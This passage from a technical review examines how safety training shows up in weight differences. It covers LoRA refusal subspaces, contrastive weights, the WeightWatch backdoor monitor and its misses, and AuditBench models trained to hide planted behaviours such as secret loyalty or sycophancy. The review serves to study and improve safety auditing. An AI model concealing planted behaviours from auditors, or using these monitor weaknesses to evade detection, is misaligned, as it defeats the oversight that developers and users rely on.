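The projection experiments are evidence against specificity, but not by themselves against completeness, because a subspace can contain everything relevant to safety and much else. A monitor that uses shared directions may raise more false alarms without missing anything.

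Later papers sometimes conflate these claims. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the entanglement result, along with other studies, to conclude that safety is "distributed across directions, ranks, and subspaces". Entanglement alone does not show this, because six directions could carry all of a model's safety and also affect its maths.

The harmfulness scores provide some evidence about completeness, although the group did not present them that way. In Llama-2, keeping the top quarter of the directions raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 2.34, and keeping the top 99% raised it to 3.15. Most of the increase therefore depended on weight changes outside the top quarter, either alone or in combination with those inside it. If the top quarter had captured the whole safety-relevant subspace, keeping more directions would not have raised harmfulness further.

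This result concerns the wider scope, all of the model's safety behaviour, because the harmful training could change weights that the original alignment had barely touched. It doesn't show that anything in the residual of ΔW contributes to safety. To test that, researchers would have to remove parts of ΔW rather than parts of a later change.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested much larger subspaces than LoX, which used six directions. Their smallest had 1% of the directions, or 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide. With those 40, Llama-2's harmfulness score was 1.81, compared with 1.74 for the unchanged model and 1.74 and 1.77 for the controls. So little of the new weight change remained after the projection that it could hardly affect behaviour. The clearest results come from the top quarter, which has 1,024 directions, and a subspace that large could mix safety with maths even if its first six directions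 did not.

### Refusal training at right angles to the original weights

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It claims that LoRA puts safety in a subspace almost orthogonal to the model's existing abilities. It used either LoRA or full fine-tuning to train instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers.

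In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 18.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy fell only from 54.5% to 53.5% on MMLU and from 45.8% to 45.6% on competition maths. Full fine-tuning on the same data reduced the attack success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy fell to 9.3% on MMLU and 32.6% on maths. The MMLU score is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form, and the researchers found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

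To explain the difference, the researchers compared the top eight input directions of the refusal update with the top eight of the model's weights before that training. For each matrix, they took the largest of the 64 pairwise cosine similarities, then reported the five matrices with the highest values. These values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The paper gives no chance level, but one can estimate it. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A model of this size has more than 200 attention and MLP matrices, and the largest entry across all of them would be about 0.06 by chance. The similarities for the LoRA directions are therefore close to chance, while those for full fine-tuning clearly are not.

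The directions may be nearly perpendicular because of LoRA's initial values rather than a property of safety. LoRA usually fills the matrix A with random numbers and B with zeros. The input directions of BA all lie in the span of A's rows, so if training changes A only slightly, they remain close to random, which would make them nearly perpendicular.

One comparison suggests that the training data also matters. Adapters trained on finance and code had higher similarities than the safety adapter and damaged general performance more. More runs with different random starting values could show how reliable that difference is.

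The paper's mathematical argument also requires more than the experiment tested. In that argument, two weight matrices do not interfere if every input direction of one is at right angles to every input direction of the other. But a model's original matrix usually has full rank, or close to it, so its input directions fill almost the whole space and any useful update must overlap with some of them. The experiment shows only that the update overlaps little with the eight strongest.

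The two studies do not contradict each other, because they compare different things.

| | Ponkshe and colleagues | *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* |
|---|---|---|
| Weight changes studied | Alignment, safety, maths and harmful training | Refusal training of an already aligned model |
| Compared with | One another | The model's weights before refusal training |
| Training method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and full fine-tuning |
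| Directions | Outputs | Inputs |
| Number of directions | Enough to hold a chosen share of the energy | Eight |
| Measure | Average squared overlap | Largest single cosine similarity |
| Chance level | Given | Not given |

The behavioural results of the orthogonal-subspace study are good evidence that training can produce a fairly specific safety change. But the effect varied by model, and in Mistral-7B the LoRA adapter reduced MMLU from 56.8% to 53.4%. The results also don't show that the top directions of an ordinary alignment change are specific to safety, since developers usually train for helpfulness and safety together. Someone who has only the base and aligned weights can't use the LoRA result to separate the helpfulness changes from the safety changes.

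### Subtracting models with opposite training

Someone who can train new models has another way to make a weight difference more specific. Fierro and Roger (2025) start with one model and fine-tune two copies. The first learns a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the second learns its opposite. They then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

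The training data comes from asking a model simple questions under two contrasting instructions, one requesting the behaviour and the other its opposite. The instructions are removed before training, so the copies have to learn the behaviour from the answers alone. Because both copies learn from the same kind of question and answer, much of what they learn about format, length and subject should be the same and cancel out in the subtraction.

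They add the contrastive difference w to a model's weights to strengthen a behaviour, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour. On unfamiliar tests of sycophancy, this changed the content of answers more effectively than adding a direction to the activations, which often changed only the tone. In another experiment, they trained a model to answer school maths questions and never refuse them, then restored its refusals using contrastive weights from a narrow set of blatantly harmful requests. The model also refused harmful questions written in the style of school maths problems. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalised well, but activation steering based on the same refusal data did not work.

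Fierro and Roger also used the difference to look for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They measured the cosine similarity between new weight changes and a contrastive difference for "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, this identified the changes from training known to cause emergent misalignment, without needing a prompt on which the model misbehaved.

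These results suggest that contrastive differences are more useful than their simplicity implies, but they do not show that the directions are specific to safety. The tests for side effects used only narrow multiple-choice questions. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as the shorter length and apologetic tone of refusals, also remains in w.

A shared feature also cancels only partly when the copies learn it at different strengths. If one copy learns to use numbered lists with strength 1 and the other with strength 0.7, the difference keeps that habit with strength 0.3. Random variation between the two training runs does not cancel either. If the variations are independent and equally large, their energies add, so w has twice as much energy from random variation as either run alone.

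Subtraction can also remove parts of the model's safety. Suppose both copies become better at recognising requests about weapons, one to refuse them and the other to answer them. Subtraction cancels this shared improvement, even though refusals depend on it. A contrastive difference can therefore be more specific than an ordinary weight difference but less complete.

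## Recovery tests on models with known planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of what safety training changed in a model, so in most experiments on safety directions, researchers can't check whether a method found everything. The most direct test of completeness is to plant a behaviour by training a model to do one specific thing, such as obeying harmful requests that contain a secret phrase, and then check whether a method based on the weight difference finds it. Since researchers know what the method should find, they can count its misses and calculate its recall, which is the share of cases it catches.

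Failing to find a planted behaviour counts against a method only if the model learned that behaviour, and training can fail to teach it. In *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, AI agents compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with its base model. They found differences between the two, but not the intended behaviour, and the post argues that the test model was at fault.

### How WeightWatch monitors a model

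Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, tracks 40 directions per layer, 20 from the attention block's output matrix and 20 from the MLP block's down-projection matrix. They leave out the last three layers for numerical stability, so a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B has 1,160 monitored directions.

While the model runs, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary conversations, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's. If a token's similarity to any direction falls outside the range by more than 0.01, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

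Suppose the similarity along one direction stays between −0.10 and 0.15 in ordinary use, and a secret phrase produces 0.40. The monitor flags the phrase, but the range now extends to 0.40, so a second use of the same phrase could pass unnoticed unless someone had acted on the first warning. The detection rates Zhong and Raghunathan report are for attacks "on first sight".

They also prove a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and another arrives. If all n come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest similarity along a given direction. The new input therefore has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. Adding these chances over t directions gives

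false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n

With 1,160 directions and 45,000 ordinary conversations, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 5%, or 10% if the separate user and assistant ranges count as separate directions. The measured rates on backdoored models were mostly below 1%. One likely reason is that the same odd conversation often has the most extreme value along many directions at once. The 0.01 margin also helps. The proof doesn't limit misses, so only experiments can show how much the monitor fails to catch.

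### Backdoors found and missed

The researchers tested the WeightWatch monitor on versions of Llama-2-7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. An early version of their paper covered thirteen models. Five had LoRA backdoors, three had backdoors from full fine-tuning, and five came from a competition whose organisers had poisoned the RLHF data. For the ICLR 2026 version, they retrained the fully fine-tuned models. The table shows the share of triggered attacks that WeightWatch flagged by the end of the model's answer.

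| Training | Trigger | Early version | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Several phrases together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of several phrases | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| LoRA | A date | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | A phrase naming a topic | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Several phrases together | 44.4% | 100% |
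| Full fine-tuning | Any one of several phrases | 74.8% | 93.3% |
| Poisoned RLHF (five models) | One secret phrase each | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The early results of 44.4% and 74.8% came from models trained on a small dataset of uneven quality, which made their answers incoherent. The researchers then generated 1,252 cleaner examples and trained three new models for each type of trigger, using different trigger words. They also saved each new model at five points during training.

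The 93.3% average covers all those saved models, including some from before the backdoor fully formed at around step 250. Every miss occurred at step 100 or 200, in models that either of two phrases could trigger, and the lowest detection rate was 64.6%. From step 300 on, the monitor flagged every attack in all nine models.

Detection of one type of backdoor rose from less than half of attacks to all of them when the test models were trained on better data. The monitor worked the same way throughout, so the improvement came from the change in the models. The early failures still show that full fine-tuning can produce a backdoor that WeightWatch often misses, although those models wrote incoherently and few people would use them.

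The monitor's clearest miss is still the LoRA model that responds to any of several phrases, which the 93–100% range in the paper's introduction does not cover. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that two of its trigger phrases, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration conversations, which would have widened the normal ranges. But when they trained a similar model with invented trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 69.7% of attacks. Common words cannot be the whole explanation, unless faults in the replica hid the improvement. The researchers had trained it on the original dataset, and some of its answers were incoherent too.

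The test can miss a backdoor for two reasons. The subspace may be too small because the backdoor acts through directions weaker than the top 20. Or the subspace may be adequate but the alarm rule inadequate, because the backdoor acts through one of the 20 without pushing the similarity outside its normal range. Repeating the test with more directions, and then with narrower ranges, would help distinguish these cases.

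Even among the 20, the most useful direction may not rank near the top. In one of the competition models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful, but it ranked twelfth in the weight difference of its attention matrix. A monitor that kept only the top ten directions per matrix would have excluded this direction, though it might still have detected the backdoor along another.

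The five competition models are also a more realistic test in one respect. The researchers compared them with the Llama-2 base model, so the weight difference reflects ordinary safety training as well as the backdoor. Measuring only the overall size of the change in activations could not distinguish the two. In one model, this method flagged 71.6% of harmful requests without the trigger but 11.5% of those with it. WeightWatch flagged every triggered request in the same model, so its separate directions had distinguished the backdoor from the refusals.

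Subtracting the base weights also mattered. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection stayed at 100% in two of the five models but fell to 45.1%, 43.1% and 7.4% in the other three. They allowed about 10% false alarms in this test, so a detection rate of 7.4% was no better than chance.

### Topics that a model was trained to forget

A secret phrase is an unusually clear target. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of a whole topic (unlearning). They calibrated the monitor on conversations without that topic, then asked the models questions about it.

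| What the model should have forgotten | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.0% |
| Hazardous biology | 36.2% |
| Harmful requests in general | 95.4% |

The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations was at most 1.8%. The monitor missed almost two thirds of the answers about hazardous biology, although the developers had trained the model to respond abnormally to this topic. Biology questions vary more than a fixed trigger phrase, so some may produce only a weak response along the monitored directions. But the result for general harmful requests shows that a varied subject does not always cause misses.

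The Harry Potter model also shows that directions can detect a behaviour without capturing all of it. The monitored directions detected most questions about Harry Potter. When the researchers suppressed the flagged directions, the model named the right series again but credited the books to R. L. Stine and invented a planet for one of the creatures. The remaining effect of the training may lie in weaker directions, in other matrices, or in monitored directions that were not flagged.

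Zhong and Raghunathan warn that their technique is dual-use, since it could help people undermine a model's safety training as well as protect it.

### Auditing with one direction per matrix

WeightWatch detects a hidden behaviour only when someone uses it. An auditor wants to find the behaviour before the model is released, without knowing what to look for. To test methods for doing this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly.

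The group planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour and others on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it. The group then used two methods to train each kind of model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. All of this training used LoRA.

In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) audited these models by reducing each weight-difference matrix to its top direction, a method they call SVD rank truncation. Most matrices in the adapters they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the top direction held at least half of the energy. They guessed that this direction carried the planted behaviour and that weaker directions carried the training not to confess. If so, discarding the weaker directions would produce a model that still had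 the behaviour but no longer hid it.

They asked each truncated model 15 general questions, inviting it to describe any unusual habits. GPT-5 then read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if a separate language model judged that one of the ten matched the planted behaviour. They repeated the whole experiment nine times.

The audits succeeded 85–98% of the time on models trained with synthetic documents, but only 18–38% on models trained with transcripts, close to the rate for existing tools. In one successful case, the model had learned to give only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, the model gave a vague answer about hedging too much, but with one direction per matrix, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

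The full adapter concealed the planted behaviour, but the adapter truncated to its top direction revealed it, so the discarded directions affected whether the model described itself honestly. This is evidence that the top direction is incomplete. An inspector who studied only that direction could find the planted behaviour but miss the training that hides it.

The group says that its explanation is unverified and that nothing in theory requires training to put two behaviours in separate directions. SVD can also blend them. Truncation weakens the whole adapter, and a model's tendency not to confess a behaviour may be more fragile than the behaviour itself. Comparing truncated adapters with uniformly scaled-down ones would help to separate these explanations.

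The failures on transcript models are just as hard to interpret, because the audit depends on a model's ability to describe its own behaviour. Before any training against confession, models taught with documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and models taught with transcripts 10.5% of the time. A transcript model could therefore keep the entire behaviour in its top direction and still fail to mention it. Testing whether the truncated model still shows the planted behaviour would be more informative than asking it to confess.

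The stable ranks of the transcript adapters were also less concentrated near 1, so one direction may have captured less of what those models had learned. The method did particularly badly with behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, and these behaviours resemble many real safety failures.

Naphade and colleagues also tried a method that does not use weights. It exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and a reference model's, which brings out words that the fine-tuned model would rarely produce. This worked about as well as rank truncation. The planted behaviours could therefore be found by more than one method, so finding one in the top direction is weaker evidence about that direction than the success rate suggests.

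### A model with 52 planted biases

Every AuditBench model has only one hidden behaviour, and the group acknowledges that this favours keeping one direction. It also briefly tested rank truncation on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of RLHF reward models. One of these biases favours numbers with a decimal place even when it is absurd, as in advice to do "15.0 push-ups".

| Directions kept per matrix | Biases correctly named | Did the auditor suspect reward models? |
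|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

The auditor could make only ten guesses, so the highest possible score was 10 rather than 52. Still, the auditor found nothing here using a cut-off that exposed most document-trained behaviours in AuditBench. The adapter's stable ranks were also much higher than those in AuditBench, which would be expected if many behaviours were spread over many directions.

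The experiment used one model and stopped at three directions, so it cannot show how many are needed to reveal the remaining biases. The third direction didn't help the auditor correctly name any more biases, but it helped the auditor find what the biases had in common. The best number of directions can therefore depend on whether an auditor wants a list of individual behaviours or the reason for them.

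Both experiments used LoRA adapters, and the group leaves open whether rank truncation would work after full fine-tuning.

### Recognising an adapter's training objective

An auditor may also want to know what kind of training produced an adapter, without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 adapters for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All changed only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks. The main groups were:

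- ten "healthy" adapters trained on preferred answers from human comparisons;
- eight trained with DPO to prefer the harmful answer;
- six trained with DPO to prefer the unhelpful answer;
- ten made without training, by writing differences in activations directly into the adapter's weights.

The other four came from an earlier pilot study.

For each matrix, Paul calculated the size of the weight change, measures of its shape such as stable rank, and the cosine similarity between its top output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. He then trained a simple classifier on these features and measured its performance with AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

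The classifier scored 1.00 in every comparison between two groups, including harmful against unhelpful DPO. Direction features mattered most, with an average weight in the classifier's formula ten times that of shape features and thirty times that of size features. In the pilot, the overall size and shape of the change after 600 steps of harmful DPO were within 4% of the healthy average, even though the models' behaviour differed most at that point.

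These perfect scores come from a test set with only two to five adapters per class. For harmful against unhelpful DPO, the query matrices alone scored 0.50 and the value matrices alone 0.83, but with five test adapters, a single wrongly ordered pair accounts for the gap between 0.83 and 1.00. The DPO runs also shared a random seed and used only 200 examples each, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those examples rather than the objective.

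Another weakness in the comparison of healthy and harmful adapters is that all the healthy ones came from supervised fine-tuning, while the harmful ones came from DPO. A classifier could therefore separate them by training method alone. Healthy adapters trained with DPO would have been a better control.

Paul also tested whether the weights predict behaviour. The models responded to 330 harmful requests, and a safety classifier judged the responses. The average attack success rate was 26.6% for harmful DPO, 15.3% for unhelpful DPO and 11.2% for the healthy adapters. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the predicted probability of drift and the attack success rate was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the adapters in the same order.

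Most of this correlation comes from the split between healthy adapters, which scored about 0.001 for drift, and DPO adapters, which scored about 0.999. The unhelpful adapters also scored high for drift, although they were only slightly more likely to help with harmful requests. Within the harmful group, the overall size of the weight change had a correlation of about 0.99 with the attack success rate. But both size and harmfulness grew with the number of training steps, so this correlation could arise even if no particular direction were responsible for the harm.

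The classifier did not generalise to the adapters made without training, giving every one of them a lower drift score than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). This shows that it depends on how an adapter was made. But models with these adapters produced only incoherent text, and GPT-4o judged none of their 300 answers harmful, so the test leaves open whether the classifier would miss a working adapter from another training method. Paul recommends calibrating such monitors separately for each method.

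He also compared the adapters' output directions with directions that identify the training objective from a model's activations. The cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.098, which he presents as evidence that the two methods provide independent signals. But the output directions of a query or value matrix describe queries or values, whereas the other directions describe the model's running activations. Because these are different kinds of coordinates, one would expect a similarity near zero regardless of what the two methods found.

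A classifier of this kind can recognise an adapter from a single reliable difference between the groups, so even a perfect score would not show that the weight-difference directions include every direction that affects safety.

### From planted behaviours to ordinary safety training

Zhong and Raghunathan give a mathematical reason why a backdoor can leave an unusually strong direction. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix using the same input activation v. At step t, the adjustment is a vector gₜ multiplied by vᵀ, scaled by the learning rate η. After T steps the matrix is

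W = W₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

The total weight change has rank 1, however long training lasts, because every step shares the same activation vector v. A fixed trigger phrase comes close to this if it produces similar activations in every poisoned example. Ordinary safety training uses thousands of different requests with varying activations, so the total change can have a much higher rank.

Evidence from activations suggests that planted behaviours are easy targets for the same reason. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow subject leaves biases that simple tools can detect, and suggests that models over-represent such training data in their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery*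 (2026) argues more generally that the interpretability of models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how they were trained.

Recall on planted behaviours therefore probably overestimates recall on ordinary safety training, so it is more useful for rejecting a method than for confirming that it works. If 20 directions per matrix miss a planted behaviour, we can't assume that they capture every refusal a developer trained in among thousands of other changes. Detecting the behaviour shows only that at least one monitored direction responds to it. A backdoor might act through ten directions, and a monitor that tracks only one of them could still detect every attack.

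Zhong and Raghunathan came closest to a recall test on ordinary training with OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities to it and had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. They compared the topics in these summaries with those in a sample of 3,000 training examples.

| Topic | Share of supervised training examples | Summaries that mention it |
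|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem solving | 7.7% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.1% | 16 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.1% | 3 |

Refusals appeared in 16 summaries although they made up only about 1% of the examples, so the strongest directions pick up some ordinary safety training. Politics was more than three times as common in the data but appeared in none of the summaries. A topic's frequency was a poor guide to whether it would show up among the strongest directions.

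The missing topic may not be a failure of the method. Short summaries can omit part of what a direction responds to. For one direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the most extreme conversation was about Chinese politics, but the ten-word summary mentioned only sentences that broke off in the middle. OLMo may also have learned to discuss politics before fine-tuning, in which case the weight difference would contain little about it. Even public training data shows only what the model read, so researchers still don't know which behaviours changed, as they would with a planted behaviour.

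## Comparison with safety directions found by other methods

Researchers have also looked for safety directions without using ΔW, for example in activations and gradients. A complete weight-difference subspace should contain those directions, or at least account for their effects. No published study seems to have measured whether the top directions of ΔW do this, although several have made related comparisons.

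### How to measure containment

Suppose another method finds a safety direction r of length 1. The share of r inside the span of the top k output directions is

share = ‖Uₖᵀr‖²

The share is 1 if the subspace contains r and 0 if r is at right angles to it. The chance level in a space of d dimensions is k/d, which is 0.15% for LoX's six directions in a matrix 4,096 wide. A share of 10% would be almost 70 times the chance level but would still leave 90% of r outside the subspace.

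Weight-difference directions can be meaningfully compared with activation directions only if they come from matrices that write directly into the model's running activations, because other matrices use different coordinates. Since a running activation is the sum of what all earlier layers have written, a direction from layer 15 has to be compared with the pooled directions from all the layers up to that point. Taking 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer gives about 600, which raises the overlap expected by chance to about 15%.

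Some methods find their directions by training a second model, and random variation between training runs lowers the overlap score. In Altaf's repeated runs, the highest overlap was 0.54, between two SmolLM2-360M code runs with matched training steps. When the data also differed, the overlap in that model fell to 0.12–0.13. Even a good match between separately trained models can therefore score far below 1.

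A low share doesn't prove that the subspace is incomplete. Suppose a matrix W receives the activation a in the base model and a + δ in the aligned model, where δ comes from changes in earlier layers. Its output changes by

(W + ΔW)(a + δ) − Wa = Wδ + ΔW(a + δ)

The old weights produce the term Wδ, so it can point outside the output directions of ΔW. For example, safety training could make a small change in an early layer that the old weights of later layers turn into a refusal. The refusal direction in those later layers would then lie outside the output directions of their own weight differences, even though safety training caused it.

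Safety training can also make a matrix respond to a pattern that was already present in its inputs. That pattern then appears among the input directions of ΔW, so a test of only the output directions misses it.

### The refusal direction and the change in activations

The best-known safety direction comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at every layer and every token position after the instruction, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions would give 160 candidate directions. They then measured how well each candidate suppressed or induced refusals and how much it changed the model's other behaviour.

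This direction describes only the aligned model, so it doesn't show what training changed. Yuki Nakamura's *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* compares it with the change in activations between base and aligned models. This comparison is the closest available substitute for a containment test on weights. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the aligned model's, then applied SVD to the matrix of differences.

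Comparing a chat model with its base model gives a misleading result if each receives its usual input. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside special formatting, while base models receive plain text, so the difference includes the effect of the formatting. When Nakamura gave both models the same format, the number of directions needed for 95% of the energy fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17. The top direction still didn't match the refusal direction, but it matched much better after Nakamura also subtracted the average change on 200 harmless questions.

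The table gives the cosine similarity between the top direction and the refusal direction, averaged over layers.

| Model | Different formats | Same format | Same format, minus the change on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With the same format, the largest change was mainly shared by harmless questions. The top directions of ΔW could also reflect such shared changes, because an ordinary SVD of the weights does not subtract the effect of harmless prompts. But these figures cover only the top direction, so the refusal direction could still lie mostly within the next dozen directions. Nakamura does not report how much of it lies there.

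The improvement in the last column is partly built into the calculation. The average column of the corrected matrix is

(aligned, harmful − aligned, harmless) − (base, harmful − base, harmless)

where each term is an average activation. The first bracket is the refusal direction as Nakamura defines it. The top singular direction tends to lie close to the average column when one shift dominates, so some agreement is expected.

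### Large directions with little effect

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Nakamura removed them from the running model's activations. The next table gives the share of 100 new harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Nothing removed | Top three directions removed | Three random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
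| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |

The top directions clearly matter more than random ones, but the number that must be removed to stop almost all refusals varies by model. One was enough for Gemma, while Nakamura puts the number at about ten for Qwen. Llama required 20, removed from a wider range of layers.

In Llama, the directions with the largest size did not always have the largest effect on refusals. Removing the largest direction alone reduced refusals to 84%, but removing only the second largest left them at 99%. Removing any one of the next three left them at 94%, the same as the random control. Refusals were at 80% after removing the top three together, but at 92% after removing the top five. With only 100 requests, some of this could be chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each further direction contributes a little less than the one before.

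In a second experiment, Nakamura trained a small network with 128 hidden units to override its ordinary answer with a "safe" label on certain inputs, and added a penalty that spread the change over many directions. At two strengths of the penalty, about the same number of directions held 95% of the change's energy. With the weaker penalty, the network still gave the safe label every time after Nakamura removed the top 80 directions, but with the stronger one, removing 40 reduced this to 10% of the time.

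In the first result, removing 80 of the 128 directions raised the rate at which the network gave the safe label from 86% to 100%. Nakamura interprets this as robustness, which would mean the 80 directions were unnecessary. But the network may instead have defaulted to the safe label after losing most of its information.

### More than one refusal direction

When Nakamura subtracted the average change on harmful requests before applying SVD, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the energy rose from 12–17 to 76–80. Most of the concentration therefore came from one shift shared across those requests.

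Nakamura connects this to work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that several independent directions control refusal and form "concept cones". A cone contains every direction formed by adding a few starting directions in non-negative amounts.

If a model has several refusal directions, finding one of them inside a subspace doesn't show that the others are there. Suppose a model has two refusal directions, r₁ and r₂, at right angles, and harmful requests activate both equally on average. The difference between average activations then points midway between them. A subspace containing only this midway direction gets a perfect score on the usual test, but it captures only half of the squared length of each refusal direction. A jailbreak that suppresses r₁ and strengthens r₂ by the same amount would not change the activation along the midway direction.

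The number of directions also seems to depend on how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of the refusal activations and weaken attacks that remove a single refusal vector. If so, a cut-off that works for a model whose refusals nearly all begin the same way may be too low for one with more varied refusals.

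These directions don't have to lie in a subspace that only harmful prompts use. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such subspace in any layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### What the base model already contributes

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model gains representations of harmful content in pre-training, and that safety training mainly connects these representations to refusals. They call this connection "routing".

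Their evidence comes from models that had refused nearly every harmful request but, after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, had attack success rates of up to 85.7%. To find out what had changed, they converted the activations after each layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer. Before the fine-tuning, the probability of refusal words rose in the later layers and ended higher than that of words that begin a compliant answer. Afterwards, the probability of refusal words still rose, but that of the compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

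A few safety examples also restored the models' refusals, and making every answer begin with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests. The phrase's effect is weaker evidence for this than the word probabilities, because a model that has begun to refuse may keep refusing only because that is the most natural continuation.

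These experiments show that a model can still recognise harm when it fails to refuse. They don't show when the model learned to recognise harm, because the fine-tuned models had already been through safety training. Base models would provide better evidence, but many of the safe answers from untuned models in the SAILS experiments may have been confused output rather than deliberate refusals.

A base model could also already have the refusal direction r, but more weakly. Suppose its activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ along r with strength 1, and safety training raises this to 2. The change then has strength 1 and points along r, so its cosine similarity with r is 1. Nakamura's high similarities are therefore compatible with a direction that safety training strengthened rather than created.

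In the whole safety-relevant subspace, the base model's contribution to the signal along r matters as much as the contribution added by fine-tuning. If the model refuses whenever that signal exceeds 1.5, both contributions are needed to pass the threshold, but ΔW contains only the one from fine-tuning.

### Directions weighted by activations

SVD of ΔW ranks directions without reference to any prompt. Wei and colleagues' ActSVD, the method behind their estimate that refusals depend on about 2.5% of the ranks, uses prompts to decide what to keep. As *LSSF* describes the calculation, researchers place the activations that a matrix W receives on harmful requests in the columns of a matrix X. They then look for the rank-k matrix M that minimises

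‖WX − MX‖²

The solution applies SVD to the outputs WX, takes the top k output directions Uₖ, and sets M = UₖUₖᵀW. M preserves as much as possible of W's outputs on those requests, even if M itself is far from W.

The same weighting would change the ranking of the directions in ΔW. On a set of prompts, direction i contributes

σᵢ² × the average of (vᵢ·a)²

to the squared output change, so a weak direction can outrank a strong one if the prompts activate it much more. The two methods also decompose different matrices. ActSVD uses the whole of W, including everything the model learned in pre-training, so its top directions can cover the base model's contribution to safety but also grammar and vocabulary. They can reflect safety training very little if ΔW is small compared with W.

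LSSF uses the activation directions to repair models that have lost their safety. The researchers fine-tune an aligned model on 500 harmful question-and-answer pairs and reverse the resulting weight change to get a "safety vector". This vector describes how to undo one kind of harmful training, so it differs from an ordinary aligned-minus-base difference. They then find the top output directions of the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with safe answers, project the safety vector onto them, and add the result to the damaged model.

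One experiment tests whether the activation directions contain the safety-relevant part of a weight change. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data, which made it refuse more but damaged some of its other abilities. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original model plus only the weight change's projection onto those directions. The first two columns give refusal rates.

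| Model | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench | BBH (difficult reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 87% | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| After jailbreak training | 92% | 98% | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Original plus projected components | 92% | 98% | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The projection kept all the measured gain in refusals without the loss of ability. This is good evidence that activation directions can separate the useful part of a safety update from a damaging part. The evidence would be stronger with a control that used either a random subspace of the same size or a scaled-down version of the whole update. The most useful comparison for ΔW would be to truncate the same update to its own top directions and see whether the results match.

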